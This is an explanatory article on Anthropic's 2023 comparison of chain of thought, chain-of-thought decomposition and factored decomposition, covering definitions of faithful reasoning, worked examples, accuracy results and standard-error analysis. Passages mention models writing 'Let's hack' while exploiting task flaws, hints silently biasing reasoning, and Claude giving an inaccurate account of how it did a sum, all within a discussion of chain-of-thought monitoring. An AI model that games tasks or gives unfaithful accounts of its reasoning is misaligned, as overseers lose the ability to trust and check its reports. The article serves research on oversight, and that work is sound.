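# Chain-of-thought, chain-of-thought decomposition and factored decomposition: the trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy

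## What is faithful reasoning, and why does it matter?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. The model can write this reasoning as free prose, or it can split the question into subquestions. It can then answer the subquestions one after another in the same text, or answer each one separately without being shown the original question. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic compared these three forms in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They found that answering the subquestions separately gave the most faithful reasoning but the lowest accuracy. They use "faithful" in a narrow technical sense.

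### Prompts, contexts and worked examples

A prompt is the text a person gives the model, typically a question and perhaps some instructions. The context is all the text available to the model while it produces one output, including the prompt and whatever the model has already written in reply. If a program calls the same model twice, each call can have a separate context, with no information passing between them unless the program copies it across.

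Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt before the real question. In an illustration from the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the example question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and the example answer is just 11. The real question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The chain-of-thought version changes only the example answer, which now states that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model follows this pattern and writes out its working for the apples too.

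Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that eight such examples were enough for Google's PaLM 540B model to reach the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. The examples are not strictly necessary. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a zero-shot variant, which has no examples and adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. When researchers use "few-shot" or "zero-shot" alone as the name of a baseline, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues do, they mean a prompt that asks for the answer straight away, with no written reasoning. More recently, developers have trained "reasoning models" to work at length in writing before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish these models' chains of thought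 from prompted ones.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the usual definition of faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation.

An explanation can be convincing and useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's decisions by highlighting random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that look better and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model decided. So neither users' approval nor their success measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also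 argue against using answer keys in the evaluation, because an explanation method should work as well on a model's mistakes as on its correct predictions.

That last point needs examples, because it is tempting to assume that a right answer and honest working go together.

Here is a correct answer with an unfaithful explanation. Claude, Anthropic's model, can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, and researchers traced the internal computation for Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had got there, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The method is sound and the answer is right, but the model had done something else. (This explanation came after the answer, where a chain of thought comes before it. The mismatch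 is of the same kind.)

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows what a wrong answer with faithful reasoning can look like. The model was asked what share of a fictional population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then planted a mistake in the working, changing 24% to 20%, and let the model continue from there. It computed 6%, which was not among the options, settled on 4.67%, and gave that as its final answer. The last step was also a mistake, since 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%. A reader who checks the working line by line will find both errors, though a single transcript cannot rule out that something else was going on inside the model.

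Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation in words approximates the process it describes and loses information, so there is nearly always some input where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is unproductive to judge a method as simply faithful or unfaithful, and they call for a graded notion instead. A graded notion makes it meaningful to say that one imperfect way of writing out reasoning is more faithful than another.

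Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. They instead measure two related properties: legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model grade the chains of thought behind correct answers to hard problems, and all five reasoning models they examined scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. But a readable and complete argument for an answer can still differ from the process that produced it.

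### Two routes from the question to the answer

A simple picture helps here. Information from the prompt can reach the answer in two ways:

- prompt → written reasoning → answer
- prompt → answer

When an ordinary language model writes its answer, it can draw on both its reasoning and the question, which is still in its context. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) calls this arrangement "full connection". The paper's ideal is a causal chain, in which the reasoning alone determines the answer. In a worse arrangement, the prompt is a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning has no influence on the answer. A reader who sees only the transcript will struggle to notice this unless the reasoning and the answer visibly contradict each other.

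Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, put the ideal into a formula. Call the question z, the written reasoning x and the answer y. An ordinary model picks its answer from the distribution p(y | z, x), which depends on both the question and the reasoning. Wang and colleagues count the process as faithful when

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x).

In other words, once the reasoning is fixed, swapping the question for a different one does not change the answer. The question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

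One kind of unfaithful reasoning is *ignored reasoning*, which is stated reasoning that the final answer does not depend on. Lanham and colleagues tested for it by cutting the reasoning short and asking the model for its answer early. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, compared with more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. They note that reasoning written after the answer is settled could still describe how the model reached it, though there are more ways for that description to be wrong.

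*Biased reasoning* is reasoning influenced by a feature of the prompt that it never mentions. For example, a user might add "I think the answer is B" to a question, and the model might then argue for B without mentioning the user's opinion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues take the idea from 2023 work by Miles Turpin and others, who found that models wrote justifications for answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

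Biased reasoning sometimes takes the direct route too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives the example of a misleading hint that changes the final answer while the chain of thought stays almost the same. But a hint can also affect the answer through the reasoning. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard calculation and found that it sometimes worked backwards, looking for intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. In such cases the answer may follow from the steps, but the problem is that the model chose them to reach that number.

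This matters for definitions that rest on the two routes, such as that of Jia and colleagues, who require a faithful chain of thought to be sufficient, complete and necessary. It is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer (in the notation above, the conditional entropy H(y | x) is low). It is complete if, once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer (the mutual information I(z; y | x) is close to zero). It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. Reasoning that the model ignores fails the necessity condition, and reasoning that a hint bypasses fails the completeness condition. But if a hint shapes every step without being mentioned, the reasoning could meet all three conditions and the reader would still not know why it supported B.

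Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought is unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that others have been too quick to say it is. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, and a written explanation has to compress this into a single sequence of words, so an omission may only make the explanation incomplete. They also find that a chain of thought that never mentions a hint can still carry part of the hint's effect on the answer, so the text is more than a made-up justification. This seems right, but an incomplete explanation is still a problem for someone who reads the reasoning to find out whether the hint was responsible.

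### Why an overseer wants faithful reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues observe that people use language models for programming, open-ended research and scientific writing, and that the results become harder to check as these tasks get harder. The process is often easier to check than the output. If a model recommends a design for a bridge, an engineer who cannot redo the whole analysis can still go through the stated steps and look for a bad one. This only helps if those steps led to the recommendation. If the reasoning is ignored, the engineer approves a calculation that played no part in the recommendation. If the reasoning is biased, the calculation may look fine even though something else in the prompt caused the recommendation.

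Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence.

Besides catching errors, people who work on AI safety want to catch models that intend to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues, a large group from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argue for automated monitors that read chains of thought and flag suspicious ones, so that someone can block the action or investigate. Models that exploit a flaw in a task have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. That frankness might be only a tendency, which training could remove. A stronger argument for monitoring is based on the structure of the transformer,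 the design behind nearly all leading models. Information moves up through a fixed stack of layers as the model produces each piece of text, and the model can send a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point, so the text serves as working memory on hard problems.

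Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, other relevant parts can stay internal. On tasks that the model can do without writing anything, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is harmless. Future models also may not keep using words in their ordinary meanings.

### Why faithfulness might cost accuracy

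Making a model answer from its written steps alone would close the direct route from question to answer, but that route is useful. Wang and colleagues note that the question helps a model to write its reasoning and also to interpret it afterwards. Written steps leave out details such as a condition in the question, the exact wording of an option, or what a pronoun referred to, and a model can fill these gaps only if it can look back at the question.

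A model that relies less on its stated reasoning can also overrule a mistake in it. In the television example, the question still gave the figure of 24%, so the model could have ignored the planted error and correctly answered 7.2%, but its reasoning would have been less faithful. Relying on the stated steps doesn't reduce accuracy when they are sound, but when they contain an error, an answer that depends on them inherits it.

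Closing the route doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. Wang and colleagues warn that if training forces the text alone to determine the answer from the start, the model may write degenerate reasoning that just gives the answer away. When they blocked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from attending to the question while it wrote its answer, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.4% on one set of science questions and rose from 92.2% to 93.4% on an easier set. With 500 questions in each set, changes of that size could be due to chance. The block was also mild, because the model kept the internal states it had formed while it could still attend to the question.

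Researchers compare methods on accuracy and faithfulness using an idea from economics, the *Pareto frontier*. A method is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose method A gets 90% of questions right and scores 0.3 for faithfulness, method B gets 85% and 0.6, and method C gets 80% and 0.5 (the numbers are invented). C is not on the frontier, and someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose it, because B is better on both. A and B are on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much accuracy one would give up for reasoning one can check. With accuracy on one axis and faithfulness on the other, the frontier forms a trade-off curve.

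Such a curve describes only the methods tried so far, and a new method can improve on it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues based theirs on three ways of prompting a single model, and left open whether further training might produce a method that beats all three on both faithfulness and accuracy.

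## How do the three methods work?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran all three methods on multiple-choice questions. With each method, the model writes its reasoning and then chooses an answer in a separate step. The researchers write the start of that answer, up to "the correct answer is choice (", so the model only has to supply a letter. The methods differ in the form of the reasoning and in what the model can see while writing it.

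The prompts for all three contain worked examples based on the same 14 questions. The researchers first wrote simple examples by hand, then added questions from the benchmarks' training sets. When they noticed the model making a particular kind of mistake, they adjusted the examples to discourage it. If an example's reasoning was poor, they sampled from the model again until it was valid, or edited it themselves.

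### Chain of thought

In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the model gets the question and its lettered answer choices, and its reply begins with "Let's think step by step". When it finishes reasoning, the researchers ask for the single most likely answer, and the model picks a letter with the question, the choices and all of its reasoning still in its context.

Take the question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", with the choices (A) Yes and (B) No. In the style of the paper's worked examples, a chain of thought might look like this:

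1. The Shins formed in 1996.
2. Paramore formed in 2004.
3. 1996 is earlier than 2004, so The Shins formed first. The answer is (A): Yes.

The chains of thought in those worked examples end with the answer, as this one does, so the model usually only repeats it in the last step. If z is the question and its choices, the model samples the reasoning x from p(x | z) and then the answer y from p(y | z, x).

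### Chain-of-thought decomposition

In CoT decomposition, the researchers ask the model to break the question into subquestions and to answer each before asking the next. They want every subquestion to be self-contained and tell the model not to ask trivial ones. When the model has all the information it needs, it writes a stop signal. As with CoT, it produces all of this in one go, in one context.

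For the question about the two bands, the model asked and answered two subquestions:

- When was the band The Shins formed? In 1996.
- When was the band Paramore formed? In 2004.

It then wrote the stop signal, and it chose (A) when the researchers asked for its answer.

The reasoning contains the two dates, but the model compares them only as it picks the letter, without writing the comparison down. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show the same difference in another example, which has reasoning from all three methods on whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the chain of thought, the model argues that a 150-pound dog is far too big for a pouch the size of a small pillowcase. In the CoT decomposition, it establishes that Scooby Doo is a Great Dane, how big Great Danes are and how big a pouch is, but doesn't compare the sizes. Although the missing step is easy to guess in both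 cases, the written reasoning is incomplete without it.

CoT decomposition changes the form of the reasoning but not the information available to the model. When the model writes "1996", its context still contains the full question and anything else the user said. If the reasoning x consists of subquestion and subanswer pairs (q₁, a₁), (q₂, a₂) and so on, the model draws the second subanswer from p(a₂ | z, q₁, a₁, q₂), where z is the original question.

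### Factored decomposition

Factored decomposition spreads the work over many calls to the model, and a program carries text from one to another. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model gets the question and the answer choices and writes a list of subquestions. A subquestion can contain a placeholder for the answer to another subquestion.
2. The program takes every subquestion that has no placeholder and puts each one to the model in a new context, without the original question, the choices or the other subquestions.
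3. The program returns the subanswers to the context in which the model wrote the list. The model then updates the list, copying some of the remaining subquestions, removing others, and filling in placeholders with the subanswers it now has.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model writes a stop signal.
5. The program collects the subquestions and subanswers and puts them in a final prompt with the original question and choices. The model picks an answer. This last step is *recomposition*.

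Neither subquestion about the bands depends on the other, so the program can send both out in the first round. The pairs that reach recomposition are identical to those in the CoT decomposition, and the model again chooses (A). This time, however, the model gave the date for The Shins with nothing in its context to indicate that the user had asked about Paramore or that the order mattered.

Suppose the user had added "I think the answer is No". In CoT decomposition, that remark would be in the model's context while it wrote both dates, and might push it towards a wrong date. In factored decomposition, the remark could reach the answering step only if the model copied it into a subquestion, because the model draws each subanswer from p(aᵢ | qᵢ), without conditioning on z.

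Some questions need more than one round. One of the worked examples in the prompt asks what surname the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer had before she married. The second subquestion makes no sense until the model has the answer to the first:

| Round | Subquestions on the list | New subanswer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record? Who is the wife of [answer 1]? What is the maiden name of [answer 2]? | LeBron James |
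| 2 | Who is the wife of LeBron James? What is the maiden name of [answer 2]? | Savannah James |
| 3 | What is the maiden name of Savannah James? | Brinson |
| 4 | None; the model writes the stop signal | |

At recomposition, the model gets the three subquestion-answer pairs, the original question and the choices (James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor), and picks Brinson. The whole process takes eight calls to the model, whereas CoT would need two. Four of the eight are for writing and updating the list (including the stop signal), three for answering subquestions and one for recomposing.

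Other questions branch, as in another worked example, where the model has to find the sum of the largest prime number and the largest odd number between 1 and 10. The model gets the lists of primes and odd numbers in the first round and the largest number in each list in the second. In the third, it adds 7 and 9.

In factored decomposition, a subquestion such as "How old is the father?" would be useless, because the model would have to answer it without knowing who the father is. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore warn the model that somebody who hasn't seen the original problem will answer its subquestions. They tell it never to write "the father" or "the teacher" without explaining who that is, and to quote any relevant passage in full. When the model answers a subquestion, they tell it to reply "Unknown" if it lacks the context, and give "What is the dog's name?" as an example. The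 model still sometimes writes subquestions that can't be understood on their own, which is one possible reason for the method's lower accuracy.

The model can also reason step by step inside an answering call. In one example for this stage, it counts the primes below 5 by going through the numbers one at a time, then answers 2. Judging by the paper's samples, only the results go on to recomposition. Someone reading the collected subquestions and subanswers would not see the counting, so factored decomposition can hide small chains of thought inside its steps.

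### What the model can see in each call

The table leaves out the fixed instructions and worked examples, which the researchers include throughout.

| Method | What the model is doing | Original question | Answer choices | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | Writing the reasoning | Yes | Yes | All reasoning so far |
| CoT | Choosing an answer | Yes | Yes | All reasoning |
| CoT decomposition | Writing subquestions and subanswers | Yes | Yes | All pairs so far |
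| CoT decomposition | Choosing an answer | Yes | Yes | All pairs |
| Factored decomposition | Writing or updating the list | Yes | Yes | Earlier lists and subanswers |
| Factored decomposition | Answering a subquestion | No | No | Only what the subquestion repeats |
| Factored decomposition | Recomposition | Yes | Yes | All pairs |

So the original question is hidden from the model only when it answers a subquestion, and even then the subquestion can reveal part of it. In one worked example, the original question is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and the only subquestion repeats it, so separating the contexts hides only the choices "Yes" and "No". The model also often writes one subquestion for each answer choice so that it can eliminate them one by one, which reveals the wording of the choices. Because the model is instructed to quote passages in full, its subquestions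 could also include any biasing text in those passages.

In the recomposition step of factored decomposition, the model sees the original question and choices again. It draws its final answer from p(y | z, x), as in CoT, so it could in principle ignore the subanswers and answer from the question alone, though it has less opportunity to do so than in the other methods.

It would be hard to leave the question out at this point, because a model given only "1996", "2004", "Yes" and "No" would have nothing to answer yes or no to. The decomposition could include another subquestion, such as whether 1996 is before 2004, and the program could use its answer. But then the final answer would depend on the model generating exactly the right last subquestion.

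In one of the paper's samples, the reasoning doesn't explain the answer the model chose in this step, even though the model wrote every subanswer in a separate context. The question is when you should watch out for vampires, and the choices are never (because vampires aren't real), at night, in dark places, and during the full moon. Using factored decomposition, the model first answered that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, and that the phase of the moon affects them. Its last subanswer was "During a new moon", which isn't one of the choices. It then chose "in dark places". Perhaps it went from a new moon to a dark night to dark places, but none of the subquestions covers this, and an earlier subanswer fits "at night" much better.

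The researchers also use the recomposition prompt to make the model rely on the subanswers. They tell the model that the subanswers were "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and that it should defer to them on all matters, although the same model wrote them. With the other two methods, they ask only for the most likely answer given what came before. So if the final answer depends more on the reasoning in factored decomposition than in the other two, some of that could be due to the instruction to defer rather than to the separate contexts.

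### Why decomposition might make reasoning more faithful

Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected factored decomposition to reduce biased reasoning because the model answers each subquestion without seeing the original prompt, which contains the source of the bias. They add that the subquestions must not contain the biasing feature. Bias can also affect which subquestions the model asks, since it sees the whole prompt when it chooses them. For example, a model that leans towards answer B could ask only about B, which would make the set of subquestions slanted even if the answer to each one were unbiased.

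The researchers expected the model to ignore less of its reasoning because the steps often depend explicitly on one another. In the basketball example, the second subquestion contains the answer to the first. If the first answering call had named a different player, the model would have asked about that player's wife, and the mistake would have carried through to the end. This argument works best for questions that form a chain. No later subquestion uses the dates of the two bands, for example, so they matter only at recomposition, where the model might still ignore subanswers that don't fit its biases. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but expected it to matter less than bias in the reasoning itself.

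The argument for CoT decomposition is weaker. "Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" suggests that explicit subquestions and subanswers are harder to ignore than free prose, for the same reason as in factored decomposition. It also suggests that it may be harder for the model to write biased subquestions and subanswers than a biased sequence of steps. It isn't obvious why, since a user's hint is in the model's context the whole time, and in the paper's own tests such hints affected CoT decomposition more than CoT.

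In an online discussion after the paper came out, one of its authors said they had no very compelling explanation for why CoT decomposition helps and did not understand it well. Factored decomposition is easier to explain, at least for bias, because the model can't be swayed by text it can't see. For CoT decomposition, there is only a difference observed in some tests and a guess that the format is responsible.

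### Earlier ways of splitting up a question

The idea of answering subquestions without seeing the whole problem predates its use with language models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues refer to the factored cognition hypothesis, which Andreas Stuhlmüller presented in 2018, that tasks can be split into small, mostly independent subtasks. Stuhlmüller worked at Ought, a non-profit that studied how to use machine learning for deliberation. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment about what a group could work out if its members "don't know the big picture". You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, and each copy might have 100 assistants of its own.

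In Stuhlmüller's version, the workers were initially people. Each person saw one question and the answers to any subquestions they chose to ask, but not the larger question that theirs came from. They could pass each other pointers to long documents, so a subquestion could refer to a whole book without containing it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' method has no pointers, so their model has to quote the text it refers to.

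Several prompting methods from 2022 also split questions up, mostly to improve accuracy. They vary widely in how much they hide from the model.

*Least-to-most prompting* hides very little of the earlier work from the model. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) have the model list the subproblems and then solve them in order, ending with the original problem. Each new prompt contains all the earlier subproblems and their solutions. For maths word problems, they merged the two stages into a single pass. In their example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The model first writes down both subquestions (how many Anna has, and how many they have together) and then answers them in the same context. This is close to CoT decomposition, except that in CoT decomposition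 the model alternates between asking and answering subquestions.

*Successive prompting* separates writing subquestions from answering them. *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to questions about a passage of text, such as who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football match. The model first writes a subquestion about which field goals were kicked in that half, then one about which was the longest, then one about who kicked it. When it writes a new subquestion or gives the final answer, it has the complex question and all earlier subquestions and answers in its context. When it answers a subquestion, it has only the passage and that subquestion. In the notation above, it draws the subanswer from p(aᵢ | d, qᵢ), where d is the passage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe this as a less flexible version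 of factored decomposition, presumably because the model writes one subquestion at a time and never has a list to revise. The passage is in the context at every step, so a misleading remark in it could affect every step.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) has no recomposition step. The model decides what to ask next using a prompt that contains the original question and the previous subanswers. A controller sends each subquestion to a separate "handler", which may be another prompt with its own worked examples or ordinary software such as a search engine. For example, to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", one handler splits the name into words, another extracts the letters and a third joins them to give "J R". The controller then returns that last subanswer as the final answer, even though the handler that produced it was not given the original question.

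Selection-inference is the strictest of these methods, and the only one whose designers made it a central aim for the answer to depend on the reasoning. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) starts with a list of facts and a question, and divides each step in two. In the selection half, the model gets the question and all the facts, and picks a few. In the inference half, it gets only the facts it picked, without the question or the earlier steps, and draws a conclusion. For example, given that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, it infers that Emily is afraid of mice. The program adds the conclusion to the list of facts and starts the next step. After a fixed number of steps, the last conclusion is the answer.

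Creswell and colleagues found that a model asked to write out its own selection often made up facts, so they had it score the existing facts and took the one it rated most likely. They argue that the model therefore can't ignore its reasoning when it produces the final answer. That is true of the inference step, where the model sees only the selected facts. In the selection step it still sees the question, so a model biased towards an answer could pick facts that lead to it. The method also benefits from questions like "what is Emily afraid of?", whose answer is itself a conclusion the model can infer from the facts. In the multiple-choice tests that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, the model still has to match its conclusions to one of the options.

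## How much accuracy does each method lose?

On ordinary questions, CoT decomposition is about as accurate as CoT, and factored decomposition is about four percentage points less accurate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured this with one model, one set of prompts and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, so the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

### The model and the questions

The model had the same base as Claude 1.3, a 2023 version of Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic had trained it to be helpful using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model, the preference model, learns to predict which replies people will like, and the main model learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. In their experiments, the researchers sampled five outputs from the main model and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, which is known as best-of-5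 sampling.

They drew 300 questions at random from the test set of each of four benchmarks:

- **HotpotQA** has questions that take several steps, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The researchers kept only the yes/no questions, because the others would have been hard to turn into multiple choice.
- **StrategyQA** also has yes/no questions, but the model has to work out for itself which steps it needs. The question about Scooby Doo and the kangaroo's pouch is typical.
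- **OpenBookQA** covers elementary science, such as whether a lighter or a heavier block speeds up more under the same force.
- **TruthfulQA** has questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, like the one about vampires.

The researchers chose HotpotQA and StrategyQA because they suit step-by-step reasoning and decomposition, and added OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA to test the methods on other kinds of questions. They also ran zero-shot and few-shot baselines. The few-shot prompt contained the same 14 example questions as the prompts for the reasoning methods.

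### Accuracy by task

The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
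| Average | 72.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

(These questions came without misleading hints. When the prompt contains a wrong suggestion from the user, factored decomposition loses less accuracy than the other methods.)

Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider few-shot prompting the most relevant baseline, since all three reasoning methods also use worked examples. CoT improves on it by 6.3 points, CoT decomposition by 5.9 points (about 94% of CoT's gain), and factored decomposition by 2.1 points (about a third of CoT's gain).

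Factored decomposition keeps 9.0 of the 13.2 points that CoT gains over zero-shot prompting, but much of that gain comes from having examples in the prompt. On TruthfulQA, the examples raised accuracy by 13.7 points without any written reasoning, and CoT added only another 4.0.

Of the 1,200 questions, CoT got about 1,032 right, CoT decomposition 1,027, factored decomposition 981 and few-shot prompting 956. Switching from CoT to factored decomposition increased the number of wrong answers from about 168 to 219, a rise of about 30%.

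The results also vary by task. On HotpotQA and StrategyQA together, factored decomposition kept a little over half of CoT's gain over few-shot prompting. On TruthfulQA, it was only two questions ahead of few-shot prompting, and on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, it was behind, with 85.7% against 88.0%. This may be because there is little to gain from splitting up a question that the model can answer from memory, while every extra step can introduce an error.

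A point of accuracy doesn't mean quite the same thing on every task, however. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions have two options here, so a model that knew nothing would still get about half of them right. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On HotpotQA, this gives a k of about 75% for CoT and 66% for factored decomposition, so a gap of about 4 points in accuracy becomes a gap of nearly 9 points in k. The assumption is crude, because models have partial knowledge and don't guess at random, but it suggests that the loss could look larger in a format where guesses are less likely to be right.

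### How much of this could be chance?

A different 1,200 questions would have given somewhat different percentages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody has written down. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the accuracies of methods A and B have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, the standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). This is the unpaired formula, which doesn't account for the two methods having possibly answered the same questions.

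The paper's accuracy table has no standard errors, but the percentages and sample size are enough to calculate them. The standard error for CoT is √(0.86 × 0.14/1,200), or about 1.0 percentage points, and for factored decomposition it is about 1.1. The 4.2-point difference between the two methods therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which puts it 2.8 standard errors from zero. The next table repeats this calculation for other pairs of methods. Its last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

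| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT minus few-shot | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 to 9.3 |
| CoT minus factored decomposition | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 to 7.1 |
| CoT decomposition minus factored decomposition | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 6.8 |
| Factored decomposition minus few-shot | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | −1.1 to 5.3 |
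| CoT minus CoT decomposition | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −2.4 to 3.2 |

So chance alone is unlikely to explain factored decomposition's lower score, though the true loss on questions like these could be anywhere from 1 to 7 points. The 0.4-point gap between CoT and CoT decomposition amounts to five questions, which is easily small enough to be chance, and CoT decomposition scored higher on StrategyQA. CoT may still be more accurate, since the interval includes a CoT advantage of up to about 3 points.

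The claim that factored decomposition keeps a third of CoT's gain is uncertain, because it depends on a 2.1-point difference between factored decomposition and few-shot prompting that could easily be zero. If CoT's true gain is 6.3 points, the interval for factored decomposition runs from none of that gain to more than four-fifths of it.

These errors are probably too large, because the methods seem to have answered the same questions. If the sample contained many hard questions, every method's accuracy would drop, but the differences between them might hardly change. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which calculates the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. An exact calculation would require the model's answers to individual questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares many pairs of models and offers the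 rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. Here that would be roughly 1.1 points. CoT's lead over factored decomposition would then be nearly four standard errors, while factored decomposition's lead over few-shot prompting would still be just under two. The rule comes from comparing different models, so it may not apply to different prompts for one model.

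The model's randomness also adds noise. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, at which the model can answer the same question differently from run to run. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Running each method several times and averaging the results could have narrowed the intervals without any new questions.

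Each task has only 300 questions, so the result for any single task is weak evidence. By the unpaired formula, CoT's lead over factored decomposition is about 1.5 standard errors on HotpotQA, 1.4 on StrategyQA, 1.0 on TruthfulQA and 2.0 on OpenBookQA. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition got seven fewer questions right than few-shot prompting. That gap is less than one standard error, too small to show that the method makes the model worse at science. It is more telling that CoT beat factored decomposition on all four tasks, which would happen about one time in 16 if the two methods were equally good.

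### What the comparison does not hold equal

A standard error measures only the uncertainty from random sampling. It doesn't show whether the comparison was fair, and the methods differed in several ways besides the form of their reasoning.

Factored decomposition uses more model calls than the other two methods, which take two per question. In its worked examples, the basketball question takes eight calls, the one about Michael Jackson four, and the one about prime and odd numbers ten. Each call also has its own instructions and examples, so the model has to process far more text.

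Extra computation often makes a complicated method look better than it is. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning strategies at equal numbers of calls and tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The simple baseline was self-consistency, in which a model writes many separate chains of thought and the most common answer is chosen. With up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, self-consistency generally beat more elaborate methods, such as debates between several copies of a model, and did about as well as they did on HotpotQA. It also beat least-to-most prompting in most tests.

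In the 2023 comparison, however, factored decomposition used more calls than CoT and scored lower. If Radhakrishnan and colleagues had given CoT the same number of calls, for example by taking a vote among several chains of thought, CoT might have scored higher than 86.0%, and the loss from factored decomposition could have been larger than 4.2 points.

More calls don't necessarily mean more reasoning, because a subanswer can be just a word or two. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead gave each method the same number of reasoning tokens. They tested four newer models on two sets of multi-step questions. With a limit of 500 reasoning tokens, the models averaged 39.0% when they reasoned in a single context and 34.2% when they split the question into subtasks, solved these in parallel and combined the results. With a limit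 of 100 tokens, the split version did better, but Tran and Kiela say the models produced no useful reasoning at that limit. Their system isn't the same as factored decomposition, but the result makes it less likely that factored decomposition did worse in 2023 only because it had too few reasoning tokens.

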